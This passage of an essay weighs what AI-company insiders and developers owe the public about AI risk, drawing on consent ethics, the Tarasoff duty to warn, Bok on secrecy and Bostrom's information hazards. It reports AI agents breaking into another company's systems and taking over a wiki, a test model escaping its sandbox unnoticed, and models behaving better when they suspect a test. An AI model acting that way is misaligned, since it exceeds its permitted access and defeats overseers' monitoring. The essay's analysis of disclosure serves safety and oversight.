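# Telling the public, and the families of AI workers, about the risks of AI

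## What people inside AI companies know, and who might be told

People who build and test advanced AI systems often learn of dangers in these systems before anyone else. They may see a model misbehave in a test months before the company sells it, or know that a safeguard works badly. They and their employers then have to decide whether they owe that knowledge to others, how much of it they can safely and lawfully share, and how to explain it to someone who has never trained a model. That person may be a government official or a newspaper reader, and is often a husband, mother or friend.

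A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models of its time. An insider is a current or former employee, a contractor or an outside tester with access to non-public information. Insiders hold risk knowledge, meaning facts or informed judgments about how an AI system or project could cause serious harm. The worst risk many of them have in mind is existential, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of human control over the future.

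Suppose an employee at an AI company is testing an unannounced model. The model reaches a computer outside its sealed test environment, and the monitoring software fails to raise an alarm. She writes this up for her manager, and at dinner that evening her partner asks how work is going.

When her partner asks how work was, an employee of an AI company can say "fine", or say that she is more frightened than she was a year ago. She can describe that afternoon's test, mention that a much stronger model is coming, or admit that the alarm failed. She could also explain exactly how the model got out, but those details would probably not interest her partner and might help a criminal. Her contract probably forbids most of these answers, but it probably allows her to say that she is frightened, as senior people in her industry do in public.

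### Five kinds of risk knowledge

Her possible answers draw on five kinds of risk knowledge:

- Personal estimates of danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).
- Facts about safety incidents, events in which an AI system caused serious harm or came close to doing so. In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.
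- Abilities of unreleased models. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed that a model stronger than its flagship product had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.
- The state of a company's safeguards. Anthropic found that it could prove its models neither dangerous nor safe, as its former team leader David Duvenaud testified in the Canadian Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026).
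- Technical detail that could help someone do harm. An example is the exact wording of a request that makes a model drop its refusal to help with a biological weapon.

The boundaries are unclear, most awkwardly when describing a safeguard could help someone get around it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what companies should reveal about the models they use for their own research and engineering, including how a company monitors those models, whether it has tried to fool its own monitors, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. Because such details could help an adversary or a misaligned model evade the safeguards, the paper recommends that companies publish summaries and give the particulars to regulators and trusted outside testers through secure channels. An insider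 talking to her partner over dinner has a similar problem. She can tell him that the monitoring sometimes fails, but if she says which behaviour it misses, she has told him how to evade it.

Unlike the other things insiders know, personal estimates can't be checked. Someone can establish from a log file whether a model left its test environment, but Hubinger's figure is a judgment, and a colleague with access to the same files might arrive at a figure half or twice as large.

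### The possible listeners

When an AI worker tells her partner about the risks, the couple can decide together whether she stays in the job, where they live and how much they save, and the partner can share some of the worry. None of this affects the model. Other relatives and friends can rethink their own plans, tell her whether she sounds reasonable, and repeat what she said to their own friends. A young child can do almost nothing with the knowledge, but may be frightened or comforted by it, depending on how the adult speaks. Few of these listeners can verify what she tells them, so they rely on how well they know her.

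An insider's colleagues can check her concern. They can rerun a test, repair an alarm or show her that she has misread a log. They can also act together. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that more than 1,000 staff of the major AI companies signed a petition in late July 2026 for a mechanism to slow AI development. If colleagues and managers do nothing, she may take the concern to someone higher. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) names a company's board and a designated government body as possible recipients of a disclosure.

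A regulator can investigate, which relatives cannot do and few colleagues would dare to do. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) describes a central office that would receive, process and investigate tips, and offer money or protection to whistleblowers, the insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Regulators especially need such tips in AI. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), they cannot determine for themselves which systems a company runs internally, what those systems can do or how staff use them. Under one statute the paper examines, a company could run a powerful internal system in breach of the rules for years, and the breach would be discovered only if a whistleblower reported it or the company eventually released the system.

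Outside testers whom a company trusts can handle technical matters that most officials could not. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

Journalists can check an insider's account against other sources and publish it, which may push a company to speak publicly. OpenAI officials knew for weeks that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki, but publicly discussed the incident only after Reuters ran a story, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

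The public includes voters, who can press for laws, and specialists, who can use facts most readers would skip. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that outside experts may spot a flaw in a company's safety tests. Biosecurity experts can start building defences if they learn in time that a model can explain new routes to a biological weapon.

### How much is secret

People inside AI companies speak openly about their fears of AI. In March 2026 a member of the Canadian committee asked Duvenaud, who had led Anthropic's alignment evaluation team in 2023 and 2024, what people in the industry say privately about jobs. Duvenaud replied that it was "not a secret insider opinion" and that employees of AI companies give their views openly on Twitter. Insiders have been just as open about extinction. In May 2023 more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed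 a statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that top executives of three leading AI companies were among them. Ghaffary notes that Elon Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20%, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

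Insiders may still understate their concerns in public. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*.

Facts about incidents come out much more slowly. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Its agents first wrote to the German wiki on 24 May, and the company acknowledged the episode on 5 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that federal regulation in the United States is so light that companies decide for themselves when to report worrying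 behaviour.

The delay before the public learns what unreleased models can do has ranged from about a month to most of a year. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, says that OpenAI finished the main training run of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, which was much better than earlier models in some areas, secret for ten months. Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model one month after its staff began to use it. Companies can also have reasons other than secrecy for a delay. OpenAI reported that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4.

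Buck, who drafted the post, tried to quantify the whole advantage. He imagined a crystal ball that would show him everything he was going to learn over the next *n* months anyway, and asked what *n* would make it as useful to him for making AI go well as a job at a frontier developer, with all the private information that goes with it. He settled on about 2.5, and the company staff he asked gave a similar median. This is a guess by an unusually well-connected researcher, and someone with no friends in the industry would presumably need a larger *n*.

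The average also covers knowledge that varies widely in importance. Buck thinks the most important inside knowledge concerns safeguards: how a company trains its models to behave, what problems turn up, and how staff deal with them. He ranks secrets about algorithms last. Some employees he knows have moderately changed their minds about the danger because of what they saw inside, while others say it made little difference. An insider's alarm is therefore weak evidence that she has seen something secret. She may not have seen much, since companies keep some information from their own staff and she learns about rival companies when everyone else does.

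Most of what the public knows about safeguards comes from system cards, the reports developers publish on their models' abilities, tests and safeguards. These reports are sometimes late or missing. According to Transformer, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers vary widely in how much they share about safeguards and monitoring. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on openness, was 40 out of 100, against 58 a year earlier, but the two scores are not strictly comparable because the index had added new indicators.

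In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI developers signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that companies held substantial private information about what their systems could do, how adequate their protections were and how serious the risks were, but had only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. The duties to governments have since grown. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but Charnock and colleagues class these among the reports the public does not see.

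Secrecy about abilities may increase again. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One participant thought a company would keep its best model internal and sell cheaper models trained from it, partly because competitors can copy a model by training on its outputs. Buck and Anders expect competition to shorten delays before release in the near term, since few companies are in a position to withhold a leading model. A company that got far enough ahead would no longer face that pressure.

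### "Nobody told us" and "nobody listened"

These two complaints describe different failures. The complaint that "nobody listened" fits warnings of extinction. Newspapers carried them in 2023, but people often dismissed them as a way for technology leaders to advertise their products, Ghaffary writes. When Coxon gave a similar warning three years later, his posts drew more than 100 million views, and members of Congress from both parties called for action. Insiders had lacked an audience that took the danger seriously until then, although it was already publicly known.

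The wiki takeover falls under "nobody told us". Even attentive readers could not have weighed it in July, because OpenAI had not mentioned it. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had treated misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) largely as a research question, to write up in publications such as system cards. It also said it had considered this case similar to ones it had already shared.

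Sometimes nobody inside the company knows about an incident either. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in from Hugging Face, weeks after it happened. Stronger protection for whistleblowers would not have helped during those weeks, because OpenAI's staff had nothing to disclose, but better monitoring might have.

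Withholding facts also makes opinions easier to ignore. If a researcher puts the chance of extinction above 10% without incident reports or test results supporting the number, readers have some reason to dismiss it. Similarly, an insider talking to her partner at dinner can share her fear more safely than anything else, but it adds little to what he could read in a newspaper, except that it comes from someone he trusts who has nothing to gain by persuading him.

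### The steps of the decision

An insider or a company that took the decision in order would go through it roughly like this:

1. Ask whether the public has a claim to the knowledge at all. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that it does, at least as regards safeguards, because companies that develop models in secret put people at risk without their knowledge or consent.
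2. Separate what is safe to tell from what is not. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The unilateralist's curse makes it worse: when any one of many people can disclose something alone, the most optimistic judge among them acts, and so a harmful disclosure tends to happen.
3. Check contracts and the law. A non-disclosure agreement forbids someone to reveal specified information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of a company, even with public facts. The law also limits people in sharing or trading on material non-public information, meaning unpublished facts that would matter to an investor.
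4. Count what silence costs the person who keeps the secret, and the organisation.
5. Find words for a serious and uncertain risk that a non-expert can follow.
6. Decide what to tell a partner, relatives, friends and children.
7. If the decision is a company's, choose how and when to report risks and accidents to the public.
8. If it is an employee's, and the company has not said enough, consider a public warning.
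9. Prepare for how people respond, including the possibility that they do nothing.

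## Whether the public is owed the information

METR's objection to secret development, that it puts people at risk without their knowledge or consent, appeals to a rule most people accept in medicine. A surgeon who operates without asking has wronged the patient even if the operation goes well. Carried over to AI, the rule gives an argument for disclosure:

1. Nobody may impose a serious risk of death on other people without their agreement.
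2. People cannot agree to a risk they do not know about.
3. Frontier developers impose such a risk on everyone.
4. Frontier developers therefore owe everyone knowledge of the risk, for as long as they go on imposing it.

### Consent to a risk

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks readers to imagine a taxi ride with their two closest relatives. A drawbridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so a sane passenger would refuse.

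Häggström compares this with the decision that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, faced in August 2025 over whether to release GPT-5. He sees three differences. Nobody has a reliable probability of disaster for the AI case. The stakes are also larger on both sides, because the release would give many millions of customers a useful product but risk eight billion lives, while the taxi driver would gain five minutes but risk four lives. Finally, the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people at risk. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman a stronger reason for restraint than the driver has.

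The difference in stakes is open to dispute, because a larger benefit is also a reason to go ahead. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept up to a 2% chance that AI causes extinction, since AI might also save humanity from other dangers. He calls this maximum his "Faust parameter". A passenger who thinks like Aaronson might want the driver to jump the bridge on the way to a hospital, but would still have grounds for complaint if the driver never asked.

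The third premise needs a threshold. Crossing a street carries some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and nobody asks the world's permission first. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people gives an expected 8,000 deaths, but Häggström hesitates to forbid something on that calculation alone, because decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He puts the present risk from AI in double-digit percentages, far above the range where that dispute matters. The threshold also has to apply to the combined risk from the whole series of models, which people may never learn if they are told about one model at a time. If every release carried a 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which drops below one half at the 35th.

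The first premise fails as it stands. In medicine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the requirement gives a veto to one non-expert, the patient. If eight billion people each held a veto over AI, one refusal would stop it, and the same rule would stop nearly everything else. Under such a rule, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), you could forbid me to drive through your town and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal. Asking people who have no power to refuse would not be getting their consent, and many of the eight billion are children.

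One substitute is hypothetical consent, which treats a risk as acceptable if reasonable people would agree to it when asked. Hansson objects that reasonable people follow different rules when they decide under uncertainty, and that nobody has shown they would reach the same decision. Someone who focuses on the worst outcome would refuse the 2% risk that Aaronson would accept. Hypothetical consent is also a poor basis for disclosure, since a company can decide what an informed public would have said without informing anyone.

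Democratic authorisation requires disclosure. Santa Clara University's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent* rejects a detailed consent form for every American as impractical and turns instead to elected officials, who in theory look out for the people they represent. Häggström wants election campaigns to centre on AI risk and voters to understand it, and wrote in 2025 that neither was the case. Even after such an election, the losing side would still bear the risk, and so would everyone abroad. American voters choose the government that regulates most of the leading companies, but they are a small fraction of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe. Häggström therefore wants binding international agreements to follow American regulation.

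Hansson's own answer is that nobody may expose a person to a risk except as part of an *equitable* system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, which holds unless something outweighs it, and asks when something does. A greater total benefit is not enough, because a factory could then poison its neighbours so long as the rest of the country gained enough. Requiring that she gain more from each risk than she stands to lose would be too strict, because it would forbid strangers to drive past her house. If she may drive past their houses too, everyone accepts the same risk and everyone gains. Hansson also lets different risks offset each other, since she may live beside a factory whose product she never buys and buy from a factory that pollutes someone else's street. He requires the system to be equitable in order to rule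 out a society whose lower class does all the dangerous work and lives barely better than it would with no society at all.

AI doesn't fit this rule well. Drivers endanger one another, but almost nobody outside a few companies could impose a risk of extinction in return, so the companies' defence has to rest on benefits. Whether those benefits are large enough, and whether they reach the people who bear the risk, depends partly on things only insiders know, such as how well the safeguards work. On Hansson's account, a company must also give sufficient reasons for exposing each particular person to a risk, and cannot simply show that total benefits exceed total harms. Hansson does not add that the person must be told the reasons, but without them she can hardly judge whether she is getting a fair share. This supports a weaker form of the consent argument, in which people who impose a serious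 risk on others owe them reasons and the facts behind those reasons.

### The duty to warn

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. They detained him briefly, found him rational and let him go. Moore's superior then asked the police to return Moore's letter and ordered staff to destroy the notes. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

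That is the account in her parents' lawsuit, and in the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) the judges decided that, if it was true, the parents could sue the therapists for failing to warn. A therapist who determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence, or who should have determined it by the standards of the profession, must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning her, warning someone likely to tell her, or notifying the police. A parallel argument for AI would go like this:

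1. Someone who knows of a serious danger to others, and has a special relationship with its source, must take reasonable care to protect them.
2. Frontier developers know of a serious danger from their models, and have such a relationship with the models.
3. Where people cannot see the danger for themselves, reasonable care includes a warning.
4. Developers therefore owe a warning to the people whom their models endanger.

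Extinction meets the condition that the harm be serious. The relationship condition matters because the common law imposes no general duty to warn people about someone else's conduct. The campus police had detained Poddar and released him, but they were not liable because they lacked such a relationship. A developer trains its model, runs it and can switch it off, so it has more control over the model than a therapist has over an outpatient. An employee's position is less clear, because a researcher who trains the model has a relationship to it like Moore's to Poddar, but a colleague who only hears about the problem does not.

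The judges in Tarasoff also cited a 1955 federal case about a nuclear test. The United States government could claim immunity for its choice of how and when to hold the test, but not for failing to give people proper notice.

The condition that the victims be identifiable is harder to meet for AI risk. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a Supreme Court of California case, a county had released a teenager who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. Within a day he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away. The majority held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because the boy belonged to "a large amorphous public group of potential targets". California had about 315,000 people on probation, and the judges thought that warning the public about all the dangerous ones would produce so many warnings that each would have little effect.

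The judges' reasons apply poorly to human extinction, even though no group is larger or more amorphous than humanity. Parents in the neighbourhood could not know whether the threat was to their own child, whereas everyone would know that extinction included them. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so the public would not have to sort through hundreds of thousands of warnings. Smaller AI harms often clearly meet the condition. For example, when a company's agents break into another organisation's computers, the victim is identifiable and can change its passwords.

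The last condition is that a warning would help. The majority in Thompson doubted that one would have, since parents already locked their doors and told their children to beware of strangers. Justice Tobriner, who had written the Tarasoff opinion, dissented. He thought the county should at least have told the teenager's mother, who could have watched him. In his view, the duty is to protect foreseeable victims, and if warning them directly is impractical, the duty is to warn someone else who can act. For AI that would usually be a regulator or a legislature, which can require better safeguards and so can do much more with a warning about extinction than a bus driver can.

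Courts have yet to settle whether AI companies have any such duty. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 American states that require therapists to warn or protect potential victims and 17 that permit it. The test case for AI is a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account the previous June, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The province claims in its lawsuit, described in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, that one phone call could have prevented the killings. In November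 OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing among other things that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

The Tumbler Ridge suits mainly concern what OpenAI knew about a user. A suit by the state of Florida comes closer to claiming a duty to warn the public about AI itself. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, alleging that they failed to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous while marketing it as safe, including for children.

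Lior says a broad duty could backfire, because a company that must act on whatever it finds has a reason to stop looking. Lior thinks courts would probably reject deliberate blindness, but a duty to publish failed safety tests would create the same temptation.

### Bok's test for secrecy

The philosopher Sissela Bok's *Secrets* (1982) helps address the question without depending on how large the risk from AI is. Bok defines keeping a secret from someone as intentionally blocking information, or evidence of it, from reaching that person. She contrasts this with lying in a passage quoted in Lee's *Bok: Secrets vs. Lies*: "every lie stands in need of justification, all secrets do not." A developer therefore does not have to justify every unpublished memo, but it would have to justify telling the public that a failed alarm had worked. Bok also admits limits to the public's "right to know", as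 Kirkus Reviews noted when the book came out.

She also denies people full control over even personal information, because full control would override the legitimate claims of people a secret might harm. A company's claim to control information about other people's safety is presumably weaker than a person's claim to control her own diary.

Bok's test for a practice of secrecy, as opposed to a single secret, is whether the people who keep it could defend it openly to those it affects. Kant had proposed a similar test, which condemns plans that would fail if their makers announced them or that would provoke universal opposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant's audience is hypothetical, because any real public would only roughly approximate the rational one he had in mind. The argument for disclosure is that a practice of secrecy is legitimate only if it passes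 Bok's test, that some of the secrecy at AI companies would fail, and that the companies should therefore disclose what that secrecy covers.

A company can publicly defend keeping a secret without revealing it. Hospitals, for example, explain why they keep medical records private without opening the records. An AI developer could likewise defend refusing to publish the wording that makes a model help with a biological weapon. It could probably defend waiting to describe a security flaw until engineers have repaired it. It would struggle to defend a rule of concealing incidents whenever they might hurt sales. Secrecy about what unreleased models can do is harder to judge, because it protects trade secrets but also stops people from preparing. A few weeks of secrecy seems defensible, but keeping the strongest model inside the company indefinitely and saying nothing about its dangers does not.

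A company that applies the test to itself will tend to imagine a friendly audience. It could try the policy on a real one by publishing what kinds of facts it withholds, for how long, and which outsiders may check. Bruno (2017) argues in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* that secrecy and transparency complement each other in self-government, and a published policy on secrets would be an example.

### The case against telling

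Estimates of extinction risk may be too uncertain to count as knowledge. Nobody can measure how often civilisations survive building superhuman AI, so an expert could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without being able to find out. Predictions of danger are often wrong even when there are plenty of cases to learn from. The American Psychiatric Association told the court in Tarasoff that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The majority in Thompson quoted an example of how this happens, in which one person in a thousand will kill and a test is 95% accurate. Among 100,000 people, the test flags 95 of the 100 killers and 4,995 harmless people, so fewer than 2% of those it flags are dangerous.

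How sure one needs to be, though, depends on what one is about to do. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is unloaded. He would say he knows this, but he would not let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger. Similarly, a suspicion about a chemical can justify changing how a factory uses it before the evidence is good enough for a textbook. The Supreme Court of California accepted that therapists predict badly and imposed the duty anyway, since a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary warning and not to a prison term. Häggström would require developers to show before release that the risk is small. The objection also applies only to estimates, such as the chance of extinction, and not to events that have already happened, such as an alarm failing to go off.

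Another objection is that most people can do very little about the risks. A nurse in Manchester who learns that a model evaded its monitors cannot retrain it or move out of range. But voters can do more together, and Häggström cites polls suggesting that a silent majority in the West wants to slow the race to superintelligence. Voters will not press for a law against a risk they have never heard of. The nurse's claim to be told also doesn't rest only on what she could do. The taxi driver should ask the passenger before the jump, even if the passenger can only refuse. The objection does support telling officials first, and in more detail.

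If the nurse can't do anything about the risk, telling her may only frighten her. That fear is a certain harm, while the catastrophe may never come. We need evidence to know how much lasting distress warnings cause, but executives have already told the public that AI might kill everyone. Test results and incident reports would mostly help people decide how frightened to be, and some would be reassuring. Someone who imposes a risk on others is also in a poor position to justify silence by saying it spares them distress. The taxi driver could not excuse making the jump without asking his passengers by saying that the question would have upset them.

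Employees also owe loyalty to the people they work with. They agreed to confidentiality in return for access, and their colleagues speak frankly because they trust each other. Researchers who expect leaks may stop writing down their doubts, and safety work would then be among the first to suffer.

Therapists faced a harder version of this conflict, because patients confide in them expecting secrecy. The Tarasoff court held that therapists must break confidentiality to avert the danger, but discreetly and only as far as is essential. An employer's claim to secrecy is hardly stronger than a patient's. Moore had already told colleagues and the police, as a loyal employee would, and his superior had ordered no further action to detain Poddar. The court found Moore immune for failing to get Poddar confined, but not for failing to warn. An AI worker whose manager has dismissed her concern is in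 a similar position, morally if not legally.

Resignation is a possible compromise. Joseph Stiglitz, who later chaired the American president's Council of Economic Advisers, recalls debating as a young professor whether the president's advisers should have resigned if the administration refused to publish an honest forecast. An adviser who resigns without explanation breaks no confidence, but the public learns only that something is wrong.

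Finally, openness may reward reckless companies. If a careful developer reports its accidents and a careless one does not, customers may conclude that the careful one is more dangerous. News that an ability is within reach can also prompt rivals to race for it, even without the technical details. If the careless company will build the model anyway, the public might be safer if the careful one kept quiet and stayed ahead.

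Häggström accepts that "if we don't do it, then someone else will" helps to explain how AI companies behave, but denies that it excuses them. He compares this reasoning, combined with commercial incentives, to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other and both end up worse off. A disclosure rule that bound every developer would remove much of the penalty for honesty, though not where the rule doesn't cover a rival. This objection is the strongest of the five, at least against a single company or employee revealing what a new model can do. It is weak against saying that a risk exists or giving a regulator the details in confidence.

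### Informing people and giving them a say

A duty to inform could mean telling people that a risk exists, giving them the evidence, or giving them a say in whether anyone takes it. The taxi driver can do any of these without the others. He can shout "this might kill us" as he accelerates. He can describe the width of the gap and his record with such jumps, then jump without waiting for an answer. Or he can ask "shall we take the quick way?" without mentioning the bridge, in which case a passenger who says yes hasn't agreed to the risk.

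Developers of dangerous technology have also treated telling people about a risk, showing them the evidence and giving them a say as separate matters. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, investigated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, although they described further work as "highly desirable" in their report, and the project exploded its first bomb in July 1945. The public had not heard of the risk, let alone seen the calculations or had a vote. In 2023 OpenAI wrote in a technical report published with GPT-4 that the model was probably not yet capable of replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and that understanding such risks would take more research. Readers learned of the risk and got some of the evidence, but OpenAI released the model without asking them. The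 executives and researchers who signed the extinction statement that year told people that a risk existed but offered neither evidence nor a say.

What a developer owes depends on which argument one accepts. Under a duty to warn, it must tell people enough to protect themselves, or tell someone who can protect them. Tatiana Tarasoff should have been told about Poddar's threat, but nobody needed her permission to treat him as an outpatient. A company that took Bok's test seriously would explain what it keeps secret and why, but could still withhold some of the evidence. Hansson's rule requires giving people reasons and a fair share of the benefits. Only the democratic version of consent also requires giving them a say, which is the most demanding requirement for a developer because people may refuse.

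People can also have more or less of a say. They might get to accept or reject a finished plan, or they might help choose among alternatives before the plan is settled, including not building the model. They can have a say through representatives who see evidence that the public does not, as legislators do with military secrets, but only if those representatives receive the evidence.

An employee can do only part of this. She can tell people that she thinks the risk is serious and sometimes give them evidence, but she cannot give them a say in whether the model runs, because she does not decide that. Her company could give them a say by making a release depend on the approval of an outside body, and a legislature could require the company to do so.

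## Sorting what can be told from what should be withheld

Some of the evidence that would help people judge the dangers of AI would also help someone cause harm. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogued the ways true information can do damage. His definition of an information hazard covers information that has not yet spread but might, and it includes very small harms. For example, Bostrom's father sometimes missed a football match because of work and avoided the news so that he could enjoy the repeat, but Bostrom's grandfather, who had watched it live, could never resist hinting at the result.

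Three of Bostrom's types matter most to someone who works on AI. A parent who keeps biscuits in a tin with a combination lock could create all of them at home:

- A data hazard comes from specific details. The parent tells the child that the combination is 471.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. The parent mentions that ordinary screws hold the hinges on, and the child works out the rest.
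- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something people could already have found. The parent announces that nobody may touch the blue tin, which has stood in plain view for months.

Bostrom's examples of dangerous data are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. A well-prepared team may need no more guidance than the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction. Sometimes a team needs only proof that something can be done.

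Repeating public information can do harm by drawing attention to it. People often overlook this attention hazard because they assume that information is safe to repeat once it is public. But an attacker must search through many ways of doing harm to find an effective one, and defenders who publish a careful ranking of their worst weaknesses do part of that search for him, even if every item was already public. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

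Bostrom thinks that in many cases it is best to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because information brings large benefits and ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. He doesn't conclude that secrecy should be the normal response. Sometimes the danger comes from knowing only part of the story, and the remedy is to tell more of it.

### Four questions about a statement

Two statements about the same subject can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so an insider should sort statements and not topics. She can ask four questions about each one:

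1. What does it add to what is public? She can compare it with what an interested stranger could find in an afternoon. Another personal estimate of the risk adds very little. A summary of scattered papers may add a lot, even if it contains no new fact, because it saves an attacker the work of finding and connecting them.
2. Who gains more from it, defenders or attackers? This depends on who hears it and what they can do. The location of a flaw in a program helps defenders if she tells only the people who maintain the program, and mostly helps attackers if she posts it online.
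3. Does the warning survive once she removes the technical detail? It usually does. People can judge a company by the fact that a model left its test environment and the alarm failed, without knowing the route it took. If nobody would believe the warning without the detail, she can show the detail to an expert who is able to check it and vouch for the warning.
4. Must a fix come first? Security researchers commonly tell a program's maintainers about a flaw and publish after the repair. They often set a deadline, so that a slow company cannot keep the flaw secret forever. Some dangers have no known repair, such as a model's tendency to behave better when it suspects a test, and waiting for one could mean never telling anyone.

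The table applies these questions to ten invented statements. It covers only the danger to others, so a contract or the law may still forbid some statements classed as safe.

| Statement | What it adds | Who gains more | Warning without the detail | Who can hear it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think the risk that AI kills everyone is 10%." | One more estimate | The public, slightly | There is no detail to remove | Anyone, now |
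| "We skipped a safety test we had promised to run." | A fact about the company's conduct | The public | There is no detail to remove | Anyone, now |
| "Our monitoring sometimes fails." | Confirmation of what experts suspect | The public | Already general | Anyone, now |
| "Our monitoring misses this behaviour." | A way past a safeguard | Attackers | "Our monitoring sometimes fails" | Engineers and a regulator now, the public after a repair |
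| "Our agent broke into another company's computers." | A new incident | Defenders | The same statement, without the method | The victim at once, the public soon after |
| "An unreleased model found serious software flaws." | A new ability | Defenders, if they hear early | The same statement, with no program named | Software maintainers first, then anyone |
| "The flaw is in this line of this program." | An exact target | Attackers, until the repair | "We found a serious flaw" | The maintainers now, anyone after the repair |
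| "This trick halves the cost of training." | A method to copy | Rival developers | "Progress may speed up" | Staff who need it, and a regulator |
| "This forgotten paper describes the worst attack we found." | Attention | Attackers | "Some published research worries us" | Officials who work on that threat |
| "Here is how to make the model help with a biological weapon." | Working instructions | Attackers | "Our safeguard has a hole" | The developer, and any other whose model shares the weakness |

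Instructions for getting past a model's biological safeguards should not be made public even after the developer fixes the model, because the same wording may work on another developer's model. It is harder to decide whether to withhold a training technique that could bring more powerful models sooner. The technique would not directly help a terrorist, and whether speeding up development counts as harm depends on how dangerous one thinks those models are.

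In spring 2026, the public learned from a leak that Anthropic was holding back its Mythos model, which it believed was a step change in cyber abilities. *AI #162*, by the blogger thezvi, covers this leak and another from the same week, which exposed the full source code of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. The news about Mythos gave software companies a reason to fix their software faster, and knowing that the model existed didn't reveal any particular flaw for attackers to exploit. Anyone could search the leaked source code line by line for weaknesses.

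### The unilateralist's curse

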